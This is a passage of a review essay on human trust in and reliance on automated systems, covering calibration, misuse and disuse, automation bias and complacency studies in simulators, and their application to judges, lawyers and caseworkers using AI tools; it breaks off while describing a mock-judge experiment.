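# Trust in automated systems and its application to AI in law

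## What trust in an automated system is, and how it differs from reliance

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that an automated system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would do harm. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying it in the 1980s, as computers began to run plants, ships and aircraft and operators moved from handling the controls to supervising the computers. The researchers worried that operators would rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins its review of the field with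 cases of both kinds.

Judges, lawyers, court staff and caseworkers are now in roughly the same position as those operators. Software sorts the documents in a lawsuit, estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court, and drafts text for briefs and judgments. The person who signs is responsible for the result, but seldom built the system and often cannot inspect it.

It is hard to ask whether someone relies on an automated system to the right degree without distinguishing trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude toward the system. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output, whatever one thinks of it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system: how well it does the task for which someone uses it. Trust and reliance can easily diverge. A judge with forty cases to hear that day may follow a score she distrusts, and a lawyer may think highly of a research tool but never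 use it because he has lost access to it.

### The plant-control experiments

Much of the early evidence came from a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran the plant on a computer and could control parts of it, such as a pump, by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust as they worked.

Muir had proposed that models of trust between people would partly apply to trust in machines. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested this in two experiments. The plant operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's overall performance. Operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, but preferred to do the work by hand when they distrusted it. A fault in one function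 of a component also lowered trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. The difference between the two matters more than either alone. For example, a hypothetical operator who rates her trust at 8 out of 10 and her own skill at 9 would tend to keep manual control, while a colleague who rates his trust at 5 and his skill at 2 would tend to hand over control, although he trusts the machine less.

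Lee's doctoral thesis under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), tested the idea in four experiments. The first showed that the effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials. In the second, a statistical model that followed each operator's trust and self-confidence over time accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The third repeated the result under different faults. These figures are high for a psychological model, but they partly reflect a standing bias for or against automation, which the model also included. This bias differed between operators and matched their general attitudes to automation. Lee and See add that reliance has inertia, meaning that people tend to go on doing what they were doing.

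According to Lee and See, trust adjusts to a fault with an exponential delay, with the largest change at the start and the rest spread over later trials. Suppose an operator's trust in a controller is 8 when a fault develops that justifies a trust of only 4, and she closes half of the remaining gap on each trial. Her trust then runs 8, 6, 5, 4.5. Throughout, she trusts the controller more than she should, even though she is responding to the evidence.

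Later work has found a weaker link between trust alone and reliance. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected the published correlations between people's stated trust and how much they used or followed automation. The weighted average was .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual results ran from −.23 to .71, and both extremes came from the plant experiments. Three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 study were negative, while Muir and Moray's were .71 and −.16, each based on six people. Patton and Wickens (2024) published a version of the review in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and judged the correlation across people "quite low".

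The two sets of findings can both be right. Patton's average reflects differences between people, whereas Lee's model describes changes in the same person from trial to trial and includes self-confidence. In Patton's own experiments, participants managed a simulated warehouse or picked out hostile ships, and they again used automation more where their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. A survey showing that judges trust a new tool would therefore tell a court little about which of them will follow it. The court would also need to ask how good the judges think they are at the task without the tool.

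### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for the ways people go wrong with automation. They defined "use" as an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. It includes automation bias, the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own search for information. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse is a fault of designers and managers, who automate a task without regard for how the change affects the remaining workers, and leave them with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

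False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs. For example, a program might check 1,000 court filings for forged signatures when only one filing has one. If it catches that filing and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it raises about 50 false alarms and one true one. A clerk who learns to dismiss the alarms will be right about 98% of the time but will let the forgery through. Lowering the program's sensitivity would reduce the false alarms, but the program would miss more forgeries.

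Misuse and disuse are kinds of conduct. The corresponding attitudes are over-trust, when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust, when trust falls short of it. These attitudes often lead to the corresponding conduct, but given Patton's figures, it is risky to infer either from the other.

### Lee and See's model

By the early 2000s, researchers had variously defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, often without noticing that they disagreed. Lee and See related these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour.

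A lawyer deciding whether to use a program's summary of a long judgment bases her beliefs about the program on last month's results, the program's display and what colleagues say about it. Her trust is the attitude she forms from these beliefs. Whether she intends to use the summary depends on her trust, but also on her workload, the effort of using the program, the risk she sees in the matter and her confidence in her own reading. Even then, a deadline or a faulty setting may keep her from doing what she intended. Because these other factors also affect what she does, Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without determining it.

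Whether the lawyer uses the program affects how much she later trusts it. She may learn how good its summary is by using it, but if she distrusts the program and leaves it closed, she learns nothing that could reduce her distrust. Lee and See infer that a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person towards constant use and a similar person towards none. The problem is worst for machinery that performs an action, such as a pump controller, because operators can observe it only while relying on it. A program that only offers advice is easier to observe, because a lawyer can read its answer and then do the work herself, though she still needs some way to find out which of them was right.

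#### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust, which they take from Lee and Moray. Performance is what the system does, including its record of reliability. Process is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether they intended it for the present use. A lawyer might trust a research tool because it has found the right cases before, because she understands how it searches reported judgments, or because a legal publisher made it for lawyers. Trust is sturdier when it rests on more than one of these bases.

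Muir had expected trust in machines to grow in stages, as it does between people, starting with predictable performance and ending with faith. In Muir's experiments with Moray, the order was reversed. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with faith. When other researchers later repeated the procedure with undergraduates, trust depended on the plant's dependability throughout. Lee and See's conclusion is consistent with both results, because they expect trust to follow whatever information people have, in no fixed order. If a court introduces a tool with a launch event and a brochure before anyone has a record of its errors, it encourages people to base their trust on the tool's stated purpose.

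#### How people arrive at it

People also process this information in different ways. In the analytic route, they gather evidence about the system, estimate the chances of success and failure, and use those estimates to decide how much to trust it. Lee and See think this is a better description of how people should set their trust than of how they do, because it takes more time and attention than most people have.

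People can also form trust by analogy, using categories and reputation, which takes less mental effort. They trust an engineer they have never met because they know how engineers train and who regulates them. Talk among colleagues works in the same way. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people had grown slow to respond to an alarm that often sounded falsely, but gossip that understated its rate of false alarms counteracted the effect. Such trust depends on the category being the right one, and it can collapse when circumstances become abnormal.

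The third route is affective, or through feeling, and Lee and See believe that it influences the other two more than they influence it. Surface features matter here, including some unrelated to how well the system performs. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as how fast it responded, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Polished legal prose may well have a similar effect, although these studies did not test it.

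### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three measures of how well a person's trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between trust and the system's actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or to its capability at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

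An imaginary legal research tool shows why one measure is not enough. The tool quotes statutes correctly 99 times in 100, but when it cites a case that a later court has overruled, it gives a warning only 55 times in 100. Three lawyers, Ahmed, Brandt and Cole, use it equally often for each task. The table gives the success rate each lawyer expects.

| | Quoting a statute | Warning of an overruled case | Average |
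|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's actual success | 99 | 55 | 77 |
| Ahmed expects | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Brandt expects | 80 | 74 | 77 |
| Cole expects | 97 | 57 | 77 |

All three are perfectly calibrated about the tool as a whole. Ahmed's trust has no functional specificity. Because he trusts the tool equally on both tasks, he wastes time retyping statutes that it had right and also cites overruled cases. Brandt knows which task the tool does better, but her trust differs by only 6 points between the tasks while the tool's capability differs by 44, which is poor resolution. Only Cole's trust would help a lawyer decide where to spend an hour of checking.

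Cole's trust may still be wrong at particular times. Suppose a supreme court overrules a whole line of cases, and the publisher doesn't update the database until the end of the month. Until then, the tool will miss far more than its usual share, and her expectation of 57, though sound over the year, will be too high. For her trust to have temporal specificity, she would need to know when the database was last updated and trust the tool less until the next update.

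Muir and Moray's result about the spread of distrust suggests another hazard. If lawyers think of the tool as one component with two functions, being embarrassed once by an overruled case could also lower their trust in its statutes. Cole would then understandably move towards Ahmed's position.

The example simplifies by putting trust on the same scale as accuracy. A person who rates their trust as "seven out of ten" on a questionnaire is not necessarily predicting a 70% success rate. Researchers can therefore more easily show that trust rises and falls with a system's capability than show that it is at the correct level.

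Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means accepting each output that is right and rejecting each one that is wrong. Cole can know that one statute in a hundred contains an error without knowing which one. She has to check the statute book to find it, and whether she does depends on the verification cost, the time and effort of an independent check. Lee and See accept that it can be reasonable to rely on imperfect automation while knowing that some outcomes will be wrong. That reasoning may be enough in a factory, but a party who loses a case because of the one erroneous statute has more reason to object to it.

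### Trust as a willingness, and trust in layers

Much of the literature on organisations uses a different definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not the person trusting can monitor or control it. This makes trust an intention, which is one step closer to action than an attitude, as Lee and See define it.

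*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, shows that the difference is partly one of wording. Both accounts include an evaluation of the other party and a decision to make oneself vulnerable, but one uses "trust" for the evaluation and the other for the decision. The paper combines the two in one model. A person compares the gains and losses they expect from using the system with those they expect from doing without it, and on that basis decides whether to rely on it. A driver may think a navigation system is good and still take the usual road to work because that road seems safer. Self-confidence, as Lee and Moray describe it, fits this model because it is part of what a person expects from doing without the machine.

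Lee and See define appropriate trust as trust that matches the system's capability. Wisniewski and colleagues reply that a person can judge the system accurately and still make the wrong decision to use it, by underrating their own ability or giving too much weight to one kind of loss. A junior lawyer might know exactly how often a drafting program errs and still defer to it because she wrongly believes she would do worse. Feedback on her own work might help her, but more information about the program would not.

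In a 2015 review that Patton summarises, Hoff and Bashir sort trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in any context, and it varies with factors such as culture and age. Situational trust depends on the task, its risks and benefits, and the user's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system, including its failures. A judge who sees a risk score for the first time has only dispositional and situational trust to go on, and she may not develop learned trust for years if nobody tells her how the defendants she released behaved.

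Lee and See report an experiment in which participants who scored high on a scale of readiness to trust machines detected more of an automated system's failures than those who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%) when the system's reliability was constant. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence, but they call this a conjecture that needs more research. The result is at least a reason to doubt that a court could protect itself by giving its tools to sceptics.

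Hoff and Bashir also expect trust and reliance to diverge when users cannot judge how much the automation is helping them, and when they have little freedom to decide. Both conditions are common in public offices. A caseworker whose manager requires the software, and who never learns what happened to the claims she refused, will rely on it heavily whether or not she trusts it.

### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

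Lee and See base their account of trust in automation on trust between people, but they concede that the analogy is imperfect. Loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, and both require intentions, which automation lacks. Lee and See respond that a system embodies its designers' intentions. Many philosophers would object that this shifts the subject from trust in the system to trust in its designers.

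Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) argued that someone who trusts can be betrayed, and not just disappointed like someone who merely relies. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. By this test, nobody can trust a risk score. If a defendant feels betrayed after a faulty score, any betrayal was by people who owed him something, such as a vendor who concealed the software's errors or an official who vouched for it.

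Onora O'Neill shifted the focus from trust to trustworthiness. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, she argued that more trust is not a sensible aim in itself, because trusting the untrustworthy does damage. To judge when to trust and when to refuse, people need evidence that the other party is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. A machine can be competent and reliable, but honesty seems to be a quality of the people who describe and sell it. A court that followed O'Neill's advice would therefore want a tool's error record and a separate reason to believe the people who compiled it.

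C. Thi Nguyen argues in "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022) that people can trust objects as well as agents. To trust something, on his account, is to stop asking whether it will do its job and to rely on it without further thought. A climber trusts her rope in this sense, and most people trust their search engine. When such a thing fails, they can feel something close to betrayal, because they had treated it as part of their own functioning. The laboratory evidence fits this account fairly well. Muir and Moray's operators monitored a system less the more they trusted it, and the correlations between trust and monitoring that Patton collected average −.31 when she excludes a study that measured requests for extra information instead of eye movements.

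One reply is that the philosophers' dispute is only about a word, and that a decision-maker can ignore it because calibrated reliance is all she needs. A judge given a score needs to know how often such scores are wrong, in which kinds of case, and how much work it would take to check. If she acts on a score exactly when the evidence supports it, it makes no difference to the defendant whether her attitude counts as trust.

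The reply seems correct for a single decision. It is less convincing for anyone designing a court's procedures, because people slide into Nguyen's unquestioning attitude and then stop collecting the evidence that calibration depends on. The reply also leaves out responsibility. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants running a simulated plant could delegate a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Trust had more bearing on whether they delegated to the machine than on whether they delegated to the supposed colleague. One explanation is that they saw final responsibility as shared with a colleague but as theirs alone when they used a machine. If so, ordinary behaviour reflects Baier's distinction to some extent.

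### Trust as a target for design

Lee and See told designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommended that a system show its past performance, how that performance varied with the situation, and intermediate results that users can follow. They also recommended simplifying the algorithms where possible. They acknowledged that the most capable system may be too complicated for anyone to understand, and that a simpler, less capable one could then give better results because its users would know when to overrule it.

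Lee later had doubts about the emphasis on calibrating trust to promote appropriate reliance. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) observe that much research has concentrated on this, and they call for a reframing now that automation is more capable and workplaces are less hierarchical.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give an example in which well-calibrated trust has little bearing on whether a person decides well. A hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI system recommends the left path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the recommendation was well calibrated, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about, and waiting or turning back might have been better than either path.

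The argument depends on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the options, the possible states of affairs and their consequences are all known or knowable. In a large-world problem, some of them are not, and the decision-maker may not even be sure of her goals. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes a small world in three ways. Someone must be able to say whether the system's output was correct. The standard of correctness must stay the same, although advice from an AI system may itself change what the user wants. And the question must be settled in advance, so that the user only has to accept or reject an answer. Researchers who study large-world decisions therefore tend to simplify them to fit the method. Benk and Sokol think a system could do more good by helping people structure a decision and choose a strategy for making it, and delegating to the system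 is only one such strategy.

Other researchers have tried to improve the mathematics of calibration by basing reliance on statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol reply that such frameworks assume known utilities and an optimal benchmark, so they work only where the problem is already settled. They acknowledge that few people would call the hiker's decision a success, however sound her reasoning, and that it will be hard to persuade people to accept an evaluation that ignores outcomes. Their case relies on argument and an invented example, and they report no experiment showing that people decide better with the kind of system they propose. They argue that researchers use trust calibration beyond its proper scope, not that trust is irrelevant.

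Legal work falls on both sides of their line. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists, whether a later court has overruled it and whether a quotation matches the statute, so a lawyer's trust in a system's answers to these questions can be right or wrong in the sense that Lee and See intended. A bail decision is mixed. A system can forecast the chance that a defendant will miss court, and a judge's trust in that forecast can be well or badly calibrated. The judge must also decide how great a chance justifies keeping someone in jail, and knowing the forecast's exact error rate does not settle that question.

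## Automation bias and complacency in the flight simulator

A lawyer who knows exactly how often a research tool errs can still miss a particular wrong answer. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied the same problem in simulated cockpits. They tested whether people would check a computer's advice against other instruments when doing so took only a glance.

In an early flight simulator experiment, run by Mosier and colleagues in 1992, one engine caught fire and a checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the other. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that 75% of the pilots shut down the wrong engine when the checklist was automated, compared with 25% when it was a traditional one.

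### Students with and without an aid

People also miss things when no computer is helping them, especially during long and dull tasks. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick therefore compared 80 students on a simple flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half without. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, says each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. This happened 100 times over eight short flights.

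For half the students, the aid announced these events on the screen and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events, which tested for errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. It gave wrong instructions on another six, which tested for errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong output. The researchers had told these students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and map were always right, and all of them later remembered that the gauges and map were accurate.

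| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Skitka counted any response to these events as noticing them, even pressing the wrong button, which partly explains why the unaided students seem so much better here than on the ordinary events. But she scored both groups the same way, so the rule does not explain the gap between them. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

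The students still did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. This comparison treats every error as equally serious. If errors on those 12 events had done twice as much harm as errors on the ordinary events, the students would have been better off without the aid.

The aid announced 94% of events, but the aided students guessed about 81% on average. By Lee and See's definition, they trusted it too little, yet they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Over-trust in the aid's accuracy therefore cannot fully explain their over-reliance.

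Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors, with correlations of .44 for omissions and .66 for commissions. Skitka's table also shows fewer errors among students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions, although she concludes the opposite in her text. The students gave these views after the flights, so some may have described the aid as responsible to explain what they had already done.

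### Pilots and accountability

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. In one event, the pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. They had a reminder of five other signs of fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

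The false memories are a problem for any profession that relies on people's own accounts of what they checked. A lawyer who says she compared a summary with the original may be sincerely mistaken.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This could mean that a sense of accountability makes people check, or that careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check.

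"Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, gave a clearer result in an experiment with students. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for speed or for the joystick task did not reduce these errors. In a later experiment, reported in "Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance", 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those held accountable.

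The added accountability may have done little for the pilots because they already answer for their decisions at work, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. The studies did not test this explanation. If it is right, reminding judges and lawyers that they are responsible would also do little, because they already know it, and changing what their managers measure might do more.

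### Second readers, warnings and prompts

Skitka also tested several remedies that organisations commonly use. She assigned 144 students to fly alone or in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems. She told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify the instructions, and learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

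The second person, the duty to verify and the prompt made no significant difference to either kind of error. Only the explanation helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary training and 3.31 for those told only that they must verify.

Nothing reduced errors of omission. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check at a definite moment, whereas they can catch an event the aid fails to announce only by watching constantly.

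### Complacency

A separate line of research studied this continuous monitoring. Pilots and accident investigators had long used the word "complacency" for a failure to monitor a system that seems to be working. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that both the quality and the consistency of the automation's performance contributed to complacency.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks at once. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four meters and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer caught 14 of them at its better setting and 9 at its worse. The setting stayed the same for some participants and alternated from block to block for others. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also to catch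 any fault the computer missed.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block. In all 11 later blocks, participants whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. Participants whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer. The researchers were surprised that it made no significant difference whether this constant reliability was the higher or the lower level. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic detection. The participants used to constant reliability then improved, but did not catch up with the others.

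*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a study of 40 people, again found that participants with other work to do detected far fewer of the computer's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the meters was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

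Moray, who had run plant-control experiments with Muir and Lee, later objected to calling this complacency. Someone with several tasks must neglect each of them some of the time, and a person who checks a reliable machine at sensible intervals will still miss some failures. To show that the person was complacent, a researcher would first have to establish how often they should have looked. The objection is good in general, and Parasuraman's participants were told to concentrate on other things. But it does not easily explain the difference between his groups, because they had the same tasks and instructions, and their computers missed about the same number of faults on average.

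### Parasuraman and Manzey's account

By 2010, researchers had studied automation bias mostly as a fault in decision-making and complacency mostly as a fault in monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. A person has limited attention, so when an aid seems to be handling one task, she shifts her attention to the others. She may stop looking at the evidence behind the aid's output, or look at it without taking it in. The aid is usually right, so she has even less reason to look next time. This can continue until she notices a failure.

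This account helps explain why expertise is a poor defence. An expert also has to divide her attention, and much of her experience with a good system consists of checks that found nothing wrong. Telling her to verify does not give her more time, and a second person may be just as busy. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The conclusion about training seems a little too strong, since explaining the errors to students in Skitka's study cut commission errors by about a third. Those students still followed more than 40% of the system's wrong instructions.

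Research in medicine suggests that divided attention is not the only cause of automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, found the bias even in people who had only one task, such as checking a scan for cancer or interpreting a heart tracing. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the evidence that contradicts the system, from strong automation bias, in which she is aware of that evidence and follows the system anyway. Lack of attention explains the weak form well, but the strong form looks more like deference to the computer.

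Which explanation matters more may depend on how hard the evidence is to get. In the 2000 experiment on accountability, a belief that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to errors of commission. In earlier work by Skitka, where people had all the relevant information at hand, the same belief strongly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. A caseworker who must open three databases to check a recommendation may not get round to it. If she follows a wrong recommendation when the contradictory document is already on her desk, excessive trust in the computer is a more likely explanation.

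People make similar errors with newer AI systems. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, reports early evidence that AI tools encourage automation bias. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

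### When people reject an algorithm's advice

Other experiments have found that people reject good advice from a computer, which human-factors researchers call disuse. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would perform. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

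Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019). In one task, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then made a final estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for work gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

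The findings are compatible because they come from different situations. Algorithm appreciation appeared among lay people who had not seen the algorithm fail, and it was weaker among people confident in their own expertise. Aversion appeared when people had watched the algorithm err and then deliberately chose whether to use it. Automation bias appeared in people who already had an aid and had to respond to its output quickly, often while doing something else. They knew the aid made mistakes but did not always notice them as they happened. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that a student missed returned to normal by itself after ten seconds.

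The same person could therefore trust a system too little at first and too much later. A judge might oppose buying a research tool because she saw it make an absurd mistake at a demonstration, and then, once the court has installed it, follow its answers on a busy afternoon without checking them.

### The professional who signs

Suppose a lawyer must approve 30 computer-written summaries of witness statements before a hearing the next morning. If the program's earlier summaries seemed sound, Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts that she will check these less closely. She may do so even if she says she doesn't trust the program. A warning about automation bias could make her more likely to check what a summary contains, but Skitka's results give little reason to expect it to help her notice what the summary leaves out. Requiring a colleague to approve the summaries too would add little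 if he has 30 of his own to check.

Her signature should help to the extent that she feels accountable for accuracy, and the risk of court sanctions for errors tends to make her feel that way. If her firm judges her by how many files she closes, it makes her accountable for speed, and accountability for speed did not reduce errors in the students' experiment.

These predictions extrapolate a long way, from students pressing buttons to lawyers reading statements. A lawyer has more training and much more to lose than a student in a simulator. But the student could check the aid in a second against a gauge that was always right. The lawyer may need an hour with a long, unclear statement, which gives her a stronger reason to skip the check.

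Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence, but they do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. On their view, the failure is probably the lawyer's if she had time to read the statements and did not. But if she had 30 summaries and only two minutes for each, much of the responsibility lies with whoever gave her the work, even though only her name is on the document.

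## Measuring reliance on mistaken advice: mock judges and benefits caseworkers

Skitka could count the wrong instructions her students followed, because a student reading the gauges had no reason to press the buttons those instructions called for. Reliance on advice is harder to measure in legal decisions. A judge who reads a wrong recommendation and reaches the same wrong conclusion may have been misled by it, or she might have made the same mistake without it.

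Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these possibilities by asking people to decide twice, first alone and then after seeing the system's advice. The researchers exclude cases where the first decision matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on herself. The remaining cases give two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are the repair rate and the resistance rate.

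- The repair rate is the share of a person's initial errors that she corrects after seeing right advice.
- The resistance rate is the share of her initially right answers that she keeps after seeing wrong advice.

A person who relied appropriately in every case would have a repair rate and a resistance rate of 1. Someone who accepted all advice would also have a repair rate of 1, but a resistance rate of 0.

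### A worked example

Suppose a caseworker and a program each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. Both are right on 60 questions, only the program is right on 20, only the caseworker is right on 10, and both are wrong on the other 10. Working alone, the caseworker gets 70 right and the program gets 80.

She now sees the program's answers and may change her own. If she keeps every answer that matches the program's, the number she gets right is 60 + (20 × repair rate) + (10 × resistance rate).

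| Repair rate | Resistance rate | Right answers | Cases in which she and the program agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (she ignores the program) | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 77 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 83 | 93 |
| 1 (she accepts everything) | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

With a repair rate of 0.6 and a resistance rate of 0.5, she does better than she would alone but worse than the program. With a repair rate of 0.9 and the same resistance rate, the pair does better than either would alone. At that resistance rate, her repair rate has to exceed 0.75 before her involvement improves on the program's own answers.

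The last column shows why agreement is a poor measure of reliance. The two agree in 70 cases before she sees any advice, including 60 they both get right and 10 they both get wrong. Judges and a risk score could therefore agree 70% of the time, as they did in a pretrial study discussed later, even if the score influenced no one.

Her agreement with the program after seeing its advice is not much more informative. In the second row, she switches to the program's answer in 17 of the 30 cases where they differed, so they now agree in 87. If the program was right in all 17, she would get 87 answers right. If she switched in all 10 cases where it was wrong and in only seven where it was right, she would get 67 right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often confuse how much people follow advice with how well they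 choose which advice to follow.

Whether the caseworker can choose well depends partly on the kind of errors the program makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could recognise, from systematic ones. If the program's errors are random, she will get the most answers right by always following it, because it is better than she is on average. If it tends to make mistakes about self-employed claimants, she can learn to check those cases.

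### Mock judges

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the timing of advice matters. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Officials see the estimate before they confirm or change it, so they never have to record a view of their own. According to figures cited in the paper, officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Automation bias may well explain the low rate of disagreement, but the figure cannot establish this, because it also counts cases in which officials would have reached the same view unaided.

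In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain, few of whom had any background in law, each judged three defendants. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements, which either all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements for the first two defendants and contradicted them for the third. Half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other half gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

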